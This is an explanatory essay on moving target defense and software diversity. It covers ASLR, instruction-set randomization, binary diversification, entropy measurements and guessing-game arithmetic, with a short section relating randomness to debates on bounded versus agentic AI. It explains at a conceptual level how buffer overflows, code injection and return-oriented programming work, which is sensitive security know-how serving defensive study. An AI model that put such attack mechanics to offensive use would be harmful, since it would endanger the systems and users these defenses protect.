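# Defending a Fixed System by Randomizing It: Moving Target Defense, Software Diversity and What They Teach About AI

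## What it means to defend by randomizing

Software diversity is the practice of producing copies of a program that do the same job but differ in details that attacks rely on, such as where a piece of code sits in memory. Moving target defense changes such details repeatedly while the system is in use. Security engineers developed both for programs with flaws that nobody has found yet or that are too expensive to fix. The most common example is address space layout randomization (ASLR), which places parts of a program at random memory addresses. *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*, a page in the Ubuntu Linux documentation, describes it as one of the most widely deployed memory protections, and most modern Linux distributions switch it on by default.

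The programs discussed here are fixed systems, meaning that their behavior does not change in response to the attacker. A fixed web server handles the thousandth suspicious request exactly as it handled the first. An adaptive attacker, however, knows which defense is in place and changes the attack based on what earlier attempts revealed. Randomizing is an attempt to reduce this advantage without making the program more intelligent.

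### One attack, many copies

Software makers have good reasons to ship identical copies. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) points out that uniform machines behave consistently, run the same applications and are easier to debug, distribute and maintain. But uniformity also makes the attacker's work easier. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, describes an attacker who downloads the program that the victims run, searches it for a flaw in private, turns the flaw into a working attack and uses it on every machine with a copy. The Slammer worm of 2003, a standard example, infected 75,000 database servers with the same code, according to lecture slides from the University of Texas.

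A machine that stays the same for a month also gives an attacker a month to study it. The *National Cyber Leap Year Program Development Framework*, from NITRD, the office that coordinates US federal computing research, adds that attackers can stockpile attacks and bring out better ones as defenses improve. They can spread the work of developing each attack over many targets and many months.

### What an attacker needs to know about memory

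A running program keeps its instructions and data in a long row of numbered bytes, and each byte's number is its address. One region, the stack, holds short-lived data for the functions the program is currently executing. Each function gets a block there, called a stack frame, which holds its variables and its return address, the address at which the program should continue once the function ends.

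Suppose a function reserves 100 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user's name. The C language does not check lengths, so unless the programmer adds a check, a 150-byte name runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is next to it. This is called a buffer overflow. If the excess reaches the return address, whoever sent the name can choose where the program goes next.

Forrest and colleagues note that to exploit the flaw, attackers have to know the distance from the start of the buffer to the return address and the exact location of the code they want the program to jump to. Both numbers are the same on identical copies, so attackers can read them off their own copy.

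An attacker can supply the code to jump to or use code already in memory. In code injection, the attacker puts machine instructions into the input and sends the program to them. To prevent this, operating systems adopted a rule that a page of memory may be writable or executable but never both, so the processor will not run anything that arrived as data. Larsen and colleagues credit this rule with stopping most code injection at negligible overhead. Attackers then turned to code reuse, which chains together pieces of code already in the program or its libraries. The rule does not stop this because those pieces are already executable, but the attacker must know where each one is.

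The Linux security project PaX, which built the first ASLR, sorts attacks into three groups in its main design document. An attacker can inject new code, run the program's existing code out of order, or alter the data that the program uses while its own code runs in the intended order. An attack of the third kind may not need an address.

All these attacks begin with a programming error, and the direct remedy is to remove the error or check every memory access. Those checks slow the program. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) observe that the industry typically adopts protections that barely affect performance, and that one that made software ten times slower would have no chance of adoption. Randomization slows programs very little because most of the work happens before the program runs or as it starts. But it leaves the error in place, and the PaX project states that finding and fixing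 bugs is not its aim.

### Where the idea came from

In *Operating system protection through program evolution* (1993), Frederick Cohen made an early proposal for defending programs by varying them. He traced many successful attacks to "the static nature of defense, and the dynamic nature of attack," as quoted in University of Auckland lecture slides on the paper, which share its title. His remedy was to have a computer automatically generate equivalent versions of a program, which always produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The versions might reorder instructions, swap variables or insert useless code. An attacker who had beaten one version might then have to start again on the next.

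The guiding principle, from Forrest and colleagues, is to "avoid unnecessary consistency". A programming language specifies what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as how far apart two variables sit in memory. Compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions, tend to fill in those details the same way every time. Forrest and colleagues wanted to randomize all such details. Correct programs never depend on them, so users would notice no change, but an attack that relied on them would fail.

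Forrest and colleagues tested this with a small change to the compiler gcc. Whenever a function allocated more than 16 bytes of stack space, the modified compiler added between 8 and 64 extra bytes, chosen at random in steps of 8. The change disrupted a published overflow attack on the Linux printing program lpr. It added negligible processor time in two test programs and used about 10 to 15% more stack space. The experiment covered only one simple attack on one program. The researchers also acknowledged that, although padding hides the distance to the return address, the operating system still kept a second copy of the attacker's input at a highly predictable address, which an attack could jump to.

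PaX randomized the memory addresses themselves, a technique known as ASLR. Sources differ on when it began. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, gives 2000, but PaX Team's *20 Years of PaX* (2012) gives July 2001. The project's first announcement, *announcing PaX* (PaX, 2000), covers only non-executable memory. In the 2012 slides, the team says it introduced ASLR "as a stopgap measure" but that things turned out otherwise. Parts of ASLR reached the standard Linux kernel in 2005, Windows with Vista in 2007, and Mac OS X, in a limited form, with version 10.5.

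The US government took up the general idea at the end of that decade. A call for ideas for changing the balance between attackers and defenders drew about 238 responses, which NITRD condensed into five categories and took to a summit in August 2009. One category was moving target defense, with the slogan "attacks only work once if at all". The following May, NITRD's *Cybersecurity Game-Change Research & Development Recommendations* (2010) described existing systems as "deterministic, homogeneous, and static" and called for research to make them less so. A 2011 federal strategic plan adopted the theme, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a related program called CRASH from 2010 to 2015.

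Researchers proposed moving target techniques faster than they gathered evidence that the techniques worked. In *Challenges of Engineering Cybersecurity*, Vagoun (2016), who worked in the federal coordination office, counted at least 40 such techniques and conceded that nobody knew how to measure their benefits systematically or compare them with one another. Evans and colleagues wrote that the benefits are often much smaller than expected. A simple game helps show why both the enthusiasm and the disappointment were reasonable.

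### A game with k layouts

A program can run in any of k layouts. The defender picks one at random, each with probability 1/k, and keeps the choice secret. The attacker prepares an exploit, an attack built for one particular flaw, that works against only one layout. The attacker takes over the program if the exploit matches the chosen layout, and otherwise the attack fails.

The attacker may have any beliefs at all about the defender, and may pick a layout by careful analysis, by habit or by rolling dice. Write q₁, q₂, …, q_k for the probabilities with which the attacker picks each layout. They sum to 1. The defender draws without regard to the attacker's pick, so the chance that the attacker picks layout j and the defender has also drawn it is q_j × 1/k. Adding up over all the layouts gives

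P(success) = q₁/k + q₂/k + … + q_k/k = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k)/k = 1/k.

The result is the same whatever the attacker believes, so a brilliant attacker does no better than a foolish one. The defender only has to make a fair random draw, without modeling the opponent, forecasting the attack or pursuing an objective during play.

Evans and colleagues use the same model but replace the layouts with a secret key of N bits. There are 2^N possible keys, so an attacker who has no information and must get the whole key right succeeds with probability 1/2^N. For a single padded buffer and an exploit that needs the exact distance, Forrest's padding has k = 8, or three bits. PaX used 16 bits to randomize the position of libraries on 32-bit Intel machines, which gives 65,536 possible positions. If each of the 75,000 servers that Slammer infected had drawn one of 65,536 positions at random, a worm that tried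 a single fixed address once per server would have captured about one of them on average.

The draw should be fair, because if the defender favors some layouts, an attacker who knows this will aim at the most likely one and succeed with probability greater than 1/k. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Pavlovic, in *Gaming Security by Obscurity*, traces this assumption to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, whose maxim was "the enemy knows the system". The attacker may know that ASLR is running, how it works and how many positions it uses, but not which position was drawn. Forrest and colleagues answered the charge of "security through obscurity" similarly, arguing that security always rests on some secret, such as a password, and that randomizing a program adds new secrets that legitimate code doesn't need.

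Drawing the layout fairly keeps the attacker's chance of success at 1/k, but it also means the defender can't take advantage of a predictable attacker. Suppose the defender learns that an attacker always aims at layout 3. Avoiding layout 3 would cut that attacker's chance to zero. But an attacker who notices or predicts the change can rule out layout 3 and will then succeed with probability 1/(k−1), slightly better than before.

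All of this depends on the rules of the game, which a real attacker will try to change. The table shows the results with eight layouts.

| Situation, with k = 8 | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One exploit, no information | 1/8 |
| The attacker has ruled out all but two layouts | 1/2 |
| The attacker has seen the draw | 1 |
| The exploit works against four of the layouts | 1/2 |
| The exploit works against every layout | 1 |
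| Three different exploits, tried in turn on the same draw | 3/8 |
| Eight different exploits, tried in turn on the same draw | 1 |

Three conditions follow, and randomizing works to the extent that they hold:

- The choice stays secret. A success rate of one in eight, or one in 65,536, becomes certainty once the attacker sees the draw.
- Different choices defeat different attacks. If one exploit works against w of the k layouts, it succeeds with probability w/k, and a defender who randomizes a detail that the exploit never uses has gained nothing. Evans and colleagues give the case of a web server with randomized memory and a flaw in the way it builds database queries. The attack goes through the queries, and the addresses are irrelevant to it.
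- The attacker gets few tries. Against a draw that stays put, each failure eliminates a layout, and t different exploits succeed with probability t/k. Drawing afresh after every try takes away what the attacker learned from the failure, though enough attempts will still get lucky in the end.

The PaX project had reached much the same list through practical work. According to its design document, an attack is fully reliable if it needs no addresses or can read them from the running program through another bug. Attackers who have to guess the addresses have only a small chance of success. This assumes that something stops the program from restarting after a fixed, low number of crashes.

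Randomizing addresses makes each guess unlikely to succeed, but another mechanism has to limit the number of guesses. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, so a monitor can count crashes and shut the service down. In its separate document on ASLR, PaX explains that the number of bits an attacker has to find depends on the bug and the attacker's skill, whereas the defender can control the number of tries. It recommends pairing ASLR with crash detection and notes that PaX itself doesn't include any.

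Evans and colleagues count it as a success for the defender when an attempted takeover ends in a crash, since a crash exposes no confidential data. That is reasonable for most servers. But if a system is useful only while it is running, like the controller of a pump or a ventilator, an attacker who guesses wrong may still do the intended damage by crashing it.

### Random, adaptive and goal-directed behavior

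The defender in the game is unpredictable without being intelligent. When people call an opponent hard to predict, they often confuse three distinct properties.

Behavior is random when a draw determines it without regard to the opponent, as in ASLR. It is adaptive when it changes with evidence about the opponent. The crash monitor adapts very modestly, by counting crashes and stopping the service at a limit. Some of the software from DARPA's CRASH program adapts much more. It diagnoses a violation, builds a filter against similar attacks and generates a repair for the underlying flaw. Vagoun compares the program's results with the biological immune system, matching address randomization to the diversity that keeps a population alive and self-repairing software to adaptive immunity.

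Behavior is goal-directed when a system chooses its actions by predicting how well each would achieve some outcome. Human intruders and chess programs both do this. The engineers who wrote ASLR had a goal, but the code does not represent it and would shuffle addresses even on a machine that nobody would ever attack. The three properties can occur separately or together. A poker player who bluffs at random intervals, watches the other players and wants their money has all three.

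The distinction bears on a dispute about how to build advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that highly capable AI could consist of many bounded services instead of one general agent. Each service performs a defined task, such as translating a text or designing a component, within limits of time and resources, and has no goals beyond that task. Together, enough services might do whatever people would want from a general agent, including developing new services. This could make AI safer because no single system would need broad, long-term goals of its own.

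Critics reply that bounded systems do badly where there is an opponent, as in war, fraud or computer intrusion. A service that always behaves the same way is vulnerable like the web server, because somebody will study it until they find an input that defeats it. The critics argue that whoever uses a system that models its opponents and changes its plans will tend to win, so competition will push developers toward the agents that Drexler hoped to avoid. The objection is partly mistaken, because Drexler expected developers, with help from AI, to keep revising the services. But revision takes time, and an attacker can do a lot between versions.

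Randomness looks like a way to cover that interval. In the k-layout game, a fair draw has no goals, yet it limits even the cleverest opponent to a 1/k chance of success. If an adversarial setting demanded only unpredictability, that result would settle the matter in Drexler's favor. The critics can accept the arithmetic but question whether its conditions hold. An opponent who adapts will look for a leak, an attack that works against every layout or a way to keep guessing. The draw cannot detect any of this, so something else must, such as a crash counter, a team of engineers or an adaptive program. The disagreement is then about how much it must understand.

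Randomization is also harder to apply to AI models. Memory addresses are good to randomize because a programming language's rules separate what a program must do from what is arbitrary, and legitimate users only care about the former. The developers of a trained model did not specify which features of an image or a sentence it should respond to, so it is much harder to find a detail that attacks depend on and ordinary use does not.

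## Choosing what to randomize: addresses, instructions and code

The detail to randomize should be one that attacks need and legitimate use does not. Evans and colleagues turn this rule into two conditions on Sₖ, the version of the original program S that the defender produces with a secret key k. For every legitimate input x, Sₖ(x) must be equivalent to S(x), though how strictly depends on the service. For every attack input a that the defense targets, Sₖ(a) must differ from S(a). Where the original program would give the attacker control, the randomized one does something harmless, such as crashing. An attacker who learns k can adjust the input so that it works again.

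Details that meet both conditions are easiest to find where the programming language leaves behavior undefined, as with the buffer overflow in the previous section. A tool can rearrange memory without understanding what the program is for. Evans and colleagues contrast this with changing a program's higher-level behavior, where someone who understands the application usually has to write the variants by hand, so there will be only a few.

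Larsen and colleagues organize their survey around what to randomize and when in a program's life to do it. The main candidates for randomization are memory addresses, the encoding of instructions and the arrangement of the code.

### Address space layout randomization

When a program starts, the operating system gives it a range of addresses and arranges its parts there. *A Leak-Resilient Dual Stack Scheme for Backward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity* (2018) describes the arrangement on 64-bit Linux. The program's own code and fixed data sit at the low end, followed by the heap, which holds data that the program requests as it runs. The stack starts at the high end and grows downward. Below it is the mapping area, which holds large blocks of data and the shared libraries, collections of functions that many programs use. Each part starts at the same address on every run unless ASLR is on, in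 which case the kernel (the core of the operating system) adds a random offset to the starting address of the program, the heap, the mapping area and the stack.

Some of the offsets depend on others. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), a study that measured ASLR on Linux, Windows and macOS, reports that current Linux has three main starting points, one each for the program, the libraries and the stack. The kernel places the heap at a further random distance from the end of the program. It usually puts libraries directly next to one another or leaves small random gaps between them.

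Everything inside a block moves together. Suppose a function sits 50,000 bytes into a library. If the library starts at address 7,000,000 on one run and 9,200,000 on the next, the function is at 7,050,000 and then at 9,250,000. Its distance from every other function in the library is the same both times. The block moves as a unit because pieces of a program refer to one another by distance, for example by jumping 300 bytes forward, and those references stay correct if the whole block moves. The compiler must produce position-independent code, which works wherever the loader puts it. Moving the pieces separately would require a tool to find and correct every reference between them. But because the pieces move together, a single leaked address reveals the position of the whole block.

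#### How many bits

Operating systems allocate memory in pages, which are 4 kilobytes (2¹² bytes) on Intel machines. A block has to start at the beginning of a page, so the lowest 12 bits of its address are always zero and can't be random. A program on a typical 64-bit Intel machine has 47 bits of address to use, so ASLR could randomize at most 47 − 12 = 35 bits. Apple's M1 processor has 16-kilobyte pages, which fix two more bits and lower the maximum to 33. No system reaches these limits, partly because the stack and heap need room to grow.

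On a 32-bit machine the same calculation gives at most 20 bits. According to Evans and colleagues, PaX used 16 bits each for the program and the libraries, and 24 for the stack, which doesn't have to start at a page boundary. The 2024 study excluded 32-bit systems because so little randomness is possible there.

Counting the bits that change overstates the protection if some positions are more likely than others. The study therefore used Shannon entropy,

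H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a block lands in position i. If all n positions are equally likely, H is log₂ n, and any favoritism makes it smaller. The researchers collected more than four million samples on each of two Linux kernels, with about 60 addresses in each sample. That is still far too few to estimate every probability directly, so they used a statistical method based on how often the same value turns up more than once. The table gives their results for Ubuntu 22.04, rounded to the nearest bit.

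| Block | Kernel 5.17 | Kernel 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main stack | 31 | 31 |
| Program code | 29 | 29 |
| Main heap | 29 | 29 |
| Small library | 29 | 29 |
| Large library | 29 | 19 |
| Stack of an additional thread | 19 | 19 |
| Heap of an additional thread | 15 | 15 |

(A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time.)

Large libraries lost ten bits of ASLR entropy between the two kernels. The study attributes this to folios, a performance feature introduced in Linux 5.18 that handles memory in bigger units. A block that has to start at a multiple of 2 megabytes has 21 fixed bits at the bottom of its address instead of 12, which accounts for nine of the ten lost bits. The number of equally likely positions fell from nearly 500 million to about half a million, which put large libraries below the 20-bit level that the study uses to separate good results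 from bad ones.

Systems also differ in how often they choose new random addresses. Linux does so each time a program starts. Windows and macOS choose some addresses only when the machine boots, so a library can stay at the same address for weeks in every program that uses it. The study found that at most 19 address bits changed from one boot to the next on Windows 11, and at most 16 on an M1 Mac running native programs. It concluded that both systems often fail to randomize program code and libraries adequately.

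#### What ASLR costs

Larsen and colleagues cite Mathias Payer's measurements on SPEC CPU 2006, a standard set of processor-heavy test programs. ASLR and the position-independent code it needs slowed the programs by 2% on 64-bit machines and 9% on 32-bit machines. The slowdown was larger on 32-bit machines because they lack a convenient way to address data relative to the current instruction, so the compiler has to add instructions to work out where the data is.

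That slowdown once kept ASLR incomplete. Evans and colleagues reported in 2011 that Ubuntu prepared only its security-critical programs for full randomization, because of the slowdown on 32-bit machines and doubts about compatibility. Windows 7 randomized a program's own code only if its developer had set an option. Mac OS X Snow Leopard moved the libraries but left the program, stack and heap where they were. An attacker who finds enough useful code in a part that never moves doesn't have to guess addresses.

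#### The kernel version

Linux applies the same idea to its kernel, under the name KASLR. *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020) gives the entropy of the kernel's virtual address as at most nine bits, or 512 possible positions, compared with hundreds of millions for an ordinary program. A virtual address is the one software uses, which the hardware translates into a location in the memory chips. Linux also randomizes the kernel's physical location, within limits set by how much memory the machine has, and separately moves several large kernel regions, including the one through which the kernel reaches all physical memory and the one it uses for its heap.

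KASLR normally picks the kernel's address at boot and keeps it until the next restart. An ordinary server program can often crash and restart within a second, but a wrong guess inside the kernel may crash the whole machine. The nine bits therefore protect the kernel against guessing better than they would protect a server program, but they add nothing once an attacker has found the kernel's address some other way.

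### Instruction-set randomization

ASLR hides where code is, while instruction-set randomization hides the encoding that code must use to run. Two groups presented instruction-set randomization at the same security conference as a way to stop code injection: Kc, Keromytis and Prevelakis (2003), in *Countering Code-Injection Attacks With Instruction-Set Randomization*, and Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues (2003), in *Randomized Instruction Set Emulation to Disrupt Binary Code Injection Attacks*.

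Machine instructions are numbers. On an Intel processor, for example, the byte 11001101 begins a software interrupt, which a program can use to request something from the operating system. The simplest encoding combines each byte with a secret key using exclusive-or (XOR), which gives a 1 wherever the two inputs differ. With the key 01011010, the byte 11001101 becomes 10010111, and the computer stores this encoded byte in memory. Applying the same key again when the processor fetches the instruction restores 11001101.

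Now suppose an attacker injects 11001101 without knowing the key. The processor decodes it anyway and gets 10010111, a different instruction. In general, writing ⊕ for XOR, c for a legitimate byte, a for an injected one and k for the key,

(c ⊕ k) ⊕ k = c, while a on its own becomes a ⊕ k.

If the key byte k is uniformly random, a ⊕ k is equally likely to be any of the 256 possible bytes, whatever byte a the attacker chooses. This is the k-layout game with encodings instead of layouts.

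#### Two designs

Kc and colleagues encoded the program file and designed a processor to decode it:

1. A modified software tool encodes all the machine instructions in the file and writes the key into the file's header.
2. When the program starts, the operating system reads the key and stores it with its records for that program.
3. Each time the program gets a turn on the processor, the operating system copies the key into a special register that software can write to but not read.
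4. The processor decodes every instruction as it fetches it from memory. The kernel itself runs with decoding switched off.

No such processor existed, so the researchers tested the design on an emulator, a program that imitates a processor. They considered two encodings for machines with 32-bit instructions. XOR with a 32-bit key gives 2³² possibilities, and rearranging the 32 bits in a secret order gives 32!, or about 2¹¹⁸. But Intel's instructions vary in length, and many useful ones take only two bytes. So Kc and colleagues warned that an attacker might be able to find a 32-bit XOR key one 16-bit half at a time, which would reduce the search from about four billion possibilities to two searches of 65,536.

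Barrantes and colleagues left program files unchanged and encoded each program as it loaded. Their system, RISE, ran on Valgrind, an existing tool that translates a program's instructions as it runs. For every run, RISE generated a new pseudorandom sequence as long as the program's code, so each byte of code had its own key byte. It needed no source code or recompilation. The researchers had assumed that legitimate programs kept code and data separate, but some libraries stored tables of addresses among their instructions. RISE scrambled those tables at load time. When the program later read them as data, they didn't go through the decoder, and the program jumped to a random address. The researchers had to add a special check to handle these cases.

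#### What injected code turns into

Intel's instruction set is dense, meaning most byte values begin a legal instruction. The byte 10010111 in the example swaps the contents of two registers, the small storage slots inside the processor. Scrambled attack code might therefore run for a while and do unpredictable damage before it crashed.

Barrantes and colleagues took injected code that would normally open a command shell, scrambled it with 30,000 different random seeds and ran each version. The operating system stopped 29,945 of them (99.8%) with an error, usually because the code used an invalid address. The other 55 went into what looked like endless loops. None of the 30,000 versions opened a shell, and more than a quarter stopped at the first byte. In three real attacks on vulnerable server programs, the injected code ran for an average of three to four instructions. The researchers pointed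 out that their test program was small. A larger one has more valid addresses, so scrambled code might run longer before hitting an invalid one.

They also ran 14 complete attacks, two of them synthetic, and RISE stopped them all. But nine of the 14 also failed under plain Valgrind, because they were so fragile that merely running the program in an emulator disrupted them. Only the other five, which succeeded under Valgrind and failed under RISE, show what randomizing the instructions contributed.

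#### The overhead

RISE made programs about 5% slower than Valgrind alone, which was already very slow. Larsen and colleagues list a 62% slowdown for a web server in a later evaluation of RISE. The system also used extra memory for the key sequence and for private copies of shared libraries, each about as large as the protected code.

In the tests by Kc and colleagues, a file transfer took 39.0 seconds on the emulator and 29.2 seconds on an ordinary Linux machine. A program that kept the processor busy throughout by computing Fibonacci numbers took 93 seconds instead of about a third of a second. Emulating a processor caused nearly all of the slowdown. XOR itself takes little time, so the researchers hoped that manufacturers would build it into hardware.

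In a scripting language, the decoder can go into the interpreter, the program that runs scripts, so no special processor is needed. Kc and colleagues modified the Perl interpreter so that every keyword, operator and function call had to end in a secret nine-digit number. Injected Perl code lacked the number, so it would not run. Preliminary measurements showed no slowdown. Kc and colleagues also proposed doing the same for database queries, with a filter between the website and the database that checks the numbers and removes them. This could stop the database attack mentioned in the previous section, which randomizing memory could not. The website must also hide the interpreter's error messages from users, since these could reveal the number.

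Barrantes and colleagues listed general requirements for applying the method elsewhere. The defender must be able to tell code from data, know every source of trusted code, and add the hidden change to all trusted code and nothing else. The researchers considered JavaScript in web browsers a poor candidate because most of it arrives over the network, with no firm line between more and less trustworthy code.

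#### Why it lost most of its purpose

Non-executable memory stops the same injected code with almost no overhead, and it needs no secret or emulator. Barrantes and colleagues argued that RISE still had an advantage because an administrator could apply it to one program at a time. At the time, a system-wide ban on running code from the heap broke Java, whose runtime writes new machine code there and then executes it. This was a real inconvenience, but it hardly justified running every server in an emulator.

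Code reuse was the bigger problem. If an attacker jumps to a function that is already in the program, the defender has already encoded its instructions with the correct key, so the processor decodes and runs them as usual. Both 2003 papers acknowledged this gap. Kc and colleagues suggested also moving individual functions to random places in memory, so that an attacker would not know where to jump. Barrantes and Weiss (2006), in *Known/Chosen Key Attacks against Software Instruction Set Randomization*, added that RISE was vulnerable to attacks on its own data and to some kinds of guessing.

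*Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* says the method lost its appeal as these two developments spread. It proposes Scylla, a scheme that encrypts code partly to hide its layout, which would make the method useful against code reuse. Others kept the original purpose. Portokalidis and Keromytis, in *Fast and Practical Instruction-Set Randomization for Commodity Systems*, built a faster version for existing software. In *Global ISR*, the same researchers pointed to Stuxnet, an attack that placed malicious program files on victims' disks and launched them. If every legitimate program on a machine used a secret encoding, a foreign file would not run. This is a sensible use of the method, but it requires encoding the whole software stack.

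### Rearranging the code itself

Code-reuse attacks can use very small pieces of a program. In return-oriented programming, the attacker chains gadgets, short sequences of instructions that each end by returning to an address on the stack. The attacker puts the gadgets' addresses on the stack in order, so that each gadget's return starts the next one. Intel instructions vary in length, so starting in the middle of one can produce a different instruction, and the attacker can also use gadgets formed this way.

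ASLR moves a library and all its gadgets by the same distance. Binary diversification changes the gadgets' positions relative to one another, and sometimes changes what they do. Larsen and colleagues sort the methods by the size of the unit that they change:

- Single instructions: the compiler inserts no-ops (instructions that do nothing), replaces an instruction with an equivalent one, or changes the order of instructions that don't depend on each other. It can also keep a variable in a different register, so that a gadget that used to load one register now loads another.
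- Blocks and functions: the compiler shuffles the short runs of instructions between jumps, adding jumps to keep the program's logic the same, or puts whole functions in a random order.
- Data: the compiler reorders variables on the stack or fields inside a record and adds random padding. Some systems also XOR stored values with a secret mask. These changes are aimed at attacks that overwrite one piece of data by overflowing its neighbor.

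Each change must preserve the program's defined behavior. For instance, a compiler can rearrange the fields of a record only if no other software depends on their order.

#### How much a no-op moves

As a simplified example, suppose the compiler flips a fair coin before each instruction and inserts a one-byte no-op if it comes up heads. A gadget that comes after n instructions moves by the number of heads in n flips, which is n/2 bytes on average. The most likely distance, which is an attacker's best guess, has a probability of about √(2/(πn)).

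With n = 10,000, the compiler can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different programs. But an attacker who needs only one gadget, 10,000 instructions into the library, can guess its most likely distance from the start and succeed about once in 125 tries. For a gadget only 100 instructions in, the chance is about 8%. If the attack also needs a second gadget another 10,000 instructions further on, the attacker has to guess both distances, and the chance falls to about one in 16,000. If the attacker doesn't already know where the library starts, each of these chances is multiplied by the chance of guessing the address ASLR chose.

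Larsen and colleagues argue that entropy overstates security, because two copies can differ in many ways and still be vulnerable to the same attack. They prefer to count surviving gadgets, those that stay at the same address and do the same thing in more than one copy. An attacker could collect several copies and build an attack from the gadgets they share. They also note that nobody had measured how evenly the possible copies are distributed. If only a few functions contain instructions that the compiler can replace, the copies will be more alike than the theoretical number suggests.

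Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, tested a compiler that makes changes at the level of single instructions. The changes affected up to 99.99% of gadgets and slowed programs by 5% on average. The 99.99% figure is impressive if the attacker has to prepare the attack in advance from another copy of the program, but an attacker who can read the victim's memory while the program runs can look for the gadgets in their new places.

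### When to randomize

The work of randomizing can be divided, as in ASLR, where the compiler produces code that can run at any address and the operating system picks a random one when the program loads. Larsen and colleagues compare the stages at which a program can be randomized, from writing it to updating it. The main options are compile time, install time and load time.

A tool that randomizes a program at compile time has the source code and can identify exactly which parts are instructions. It can therefore make the widest range of changes, including changes to the operating system. The survey reports slowdowns of 1 to 11% for these methods. Programs typically spend about 90% of their time in 10% of their code, so a compiler can reduce the slowdown by making fewer changes to that 10%. One system that did this brought the slowdown down to 1%.

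The difficulty is that every customer needs a different file. Homescu and colleagues calculated the cost for the Firefox browser at Amazon's cloud prices of April 2013. A million different copies would cost between $7,020 and $13,520 to build, depending on the type of server, and $103 a day to store. Users downloaded Firefox 4 more than seven million times within a day of its release, so building a separate copy for each download would have cost about $49,000 at the lowest price. The researchers had already reduced the work by 60% by saving the results of the early compilation steps, which are the same for every copy. They suggested that app stores could produce and deliver the copies without developers or users noticing.

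If a program is randomized at install time, the vendor can send everyone the same file and the user's computer changes it. This also works for old programs whose source code is lost. But the tool has to work out which bytes of the program are instructions and which are data, and no method can do this perfectly for every program. Some tools change only the code they are sure about, so attackers can still use the rest. Others add checks while the program runs. One system, binary stirring, keeps two copies of the code, one to read as data and one to execute, and randomizes the second each time the program loads. It slowed programs by 4.6% and made their files 73% larger. Rewriting a file after installation also invalidates its digital signature, which operating systems and app stores use to check that nobody has tampered with a program.

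At load time, the operating system can check the signature on the original file and then randomize the copy in memory. Every run gets a new arrangement, which an attacker can't learn from the file. One system that shuffled fragments of code at this stage slowed programs by 1.2 to 5%, although it lacked a safeguard for cases where it misread the program. Load-time shuffling also uses more memory. Many programs ordinarily share one copy of a library, but the computer has to keep a separate copy for each program that gets its own arrangement.

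The survey found typical slowdowns of 1% to 250% for randomization methods applied after software is distributed. Most of these figures are the developers' own measurements on different test programs, so small differences between systems don't mean much.

The choice of stage also determines which attackers the defense can stop. When a vendor publishes a security update, attackers can compare the old and new files to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. If the vendor diversifies each release, thousands of artificial changes hide the real one. Randomizing at load time can't help, because the attacker compares the files before they are loaded.

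### Patches, debugging and crash reports

Identical copies of a program are easier to maintain, as Forrest and colleagues acknowledged when they first proposed making them different. A patch typically replaces certain bytes at certain positions in a file. If every customer has a different file, the vendor needs a different patch for each customer. ASLR and other load-time methods avoid this problem because they leave the files on disk identical.

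Randomizing a program's internal layout makes crash reports harder to use, even when every user has the same file. A report typically contains the address of the instruction where the program failed. The developer's server uses that address to find the responsible line of source code and to count how many users have the same problem. With ASLR, the server can subtract the library's starting address and get the same number for everyone. When each copy is arranged differently inside, the same bug produces a different number for each user, and the server can count one common failure as thousands of rare ones.

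The vendor could store a map of every copy, but this would take a lot of space, and it would have no map for copies randomized on users' own computers. Homescu and colleagues favor an earlier proposal by Michael Franz, one of their coauthors, to include in each copy the random seed that produced it. The developer can then recreate that copy, translate the report into the terms of the original program, and make a patch that fits. But the seed would also reveal the copy's whole arrangement to an attacker, so both the file and its crash reports must be kept secret.

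With instruction-set randomization, a debugger has to decode the program before a developer can read it. Kc and colleagues considered this straightforward because the key is in the program file. Programs that write or alter their own code are harder to handle because they would need to contain the key and the encoding routine, and an attacker might be able to use both.

### What is in use

Larsen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a protection must slow programs by less than 5 to 10% to be widely adopted. In 2014 they named only three that had been: non-executable memory, ASLR and stack canaries. A canary is a random value that compiler-added code places beside a function's return address. An overflow that reaches the address usually changes the canary first, and the program stops when it detects the change. On Linux, canaries have up to 56 bits of entropy and typically slow programs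 by less than 1%.

ASLR is still the main form of randomization that ordinary users have. All three major desktop systems had it in the 2024 measurements, though its strength depends on the system, the kernel version and the size of the library. The other two methods have much less documented use. Homescu and colleagues built a service that produced and distributed diversified copies of Firefox as a research project. Instruction-set randomization has mostly remained in prototypes.

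This is largely because ASLR is easy to adopt. Moving whole blocks provides less protection than rearranging their contents, but it leaves program files, signatures and patches unchanged.

| Mechanism | What is secret | Which attack it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASLR | The starting addresses of the program, libraries, heap and stack | Attacks that need an absolute address, including code reuse | About 2% slower on 64-bit machines and 9% on 32-bit ones; little trouble for patches or crash reports |
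| Instruction-set randomization | The key that encodes the program's instructions | Injected code, but not reuse of existing code | A special processor or a slow emulator for machine code, though almost nothing in the Perl test; extra memory for private library copies |
| Binary diversification | The arrangement of instructions, functions and data in each copy | Code reuse that relies on gadgets found in another copy; some attacks that overwrite neighboring data | Typically 1 to 11% slower when done at compile time; separate builds, individual patches and harder crash reports |

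## Counting the guesses an attack needs

PaX gave a library on a 32-bit machine 65,536 possible positions. The protection this provides depends on how fast an attacker can guess and how much they learn from each wrong guess.

### Fixed choices and fresh draws

Suppose the random choice has N bits and each try tells the attacker only whether the whole guess was right. If the choice stays fixed, the attacker can go through the 2^N values in order without repeating any. The right value is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the probability of succeeding on exactly try t is 1/2^N for every t from 1 to 2^N. The expected number of tries is

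(1 + 2 + … + 2^N)/2^N = (2^N + 1)/2 ≈ 2^(N−1).

If the defender draws a new value after every try, the attacker gains nothing by ruling out old values. Each try succeeds with probability p = 1/2^N, regardless of earlier tries, and the expected number of tries is 1/p = 2^N.

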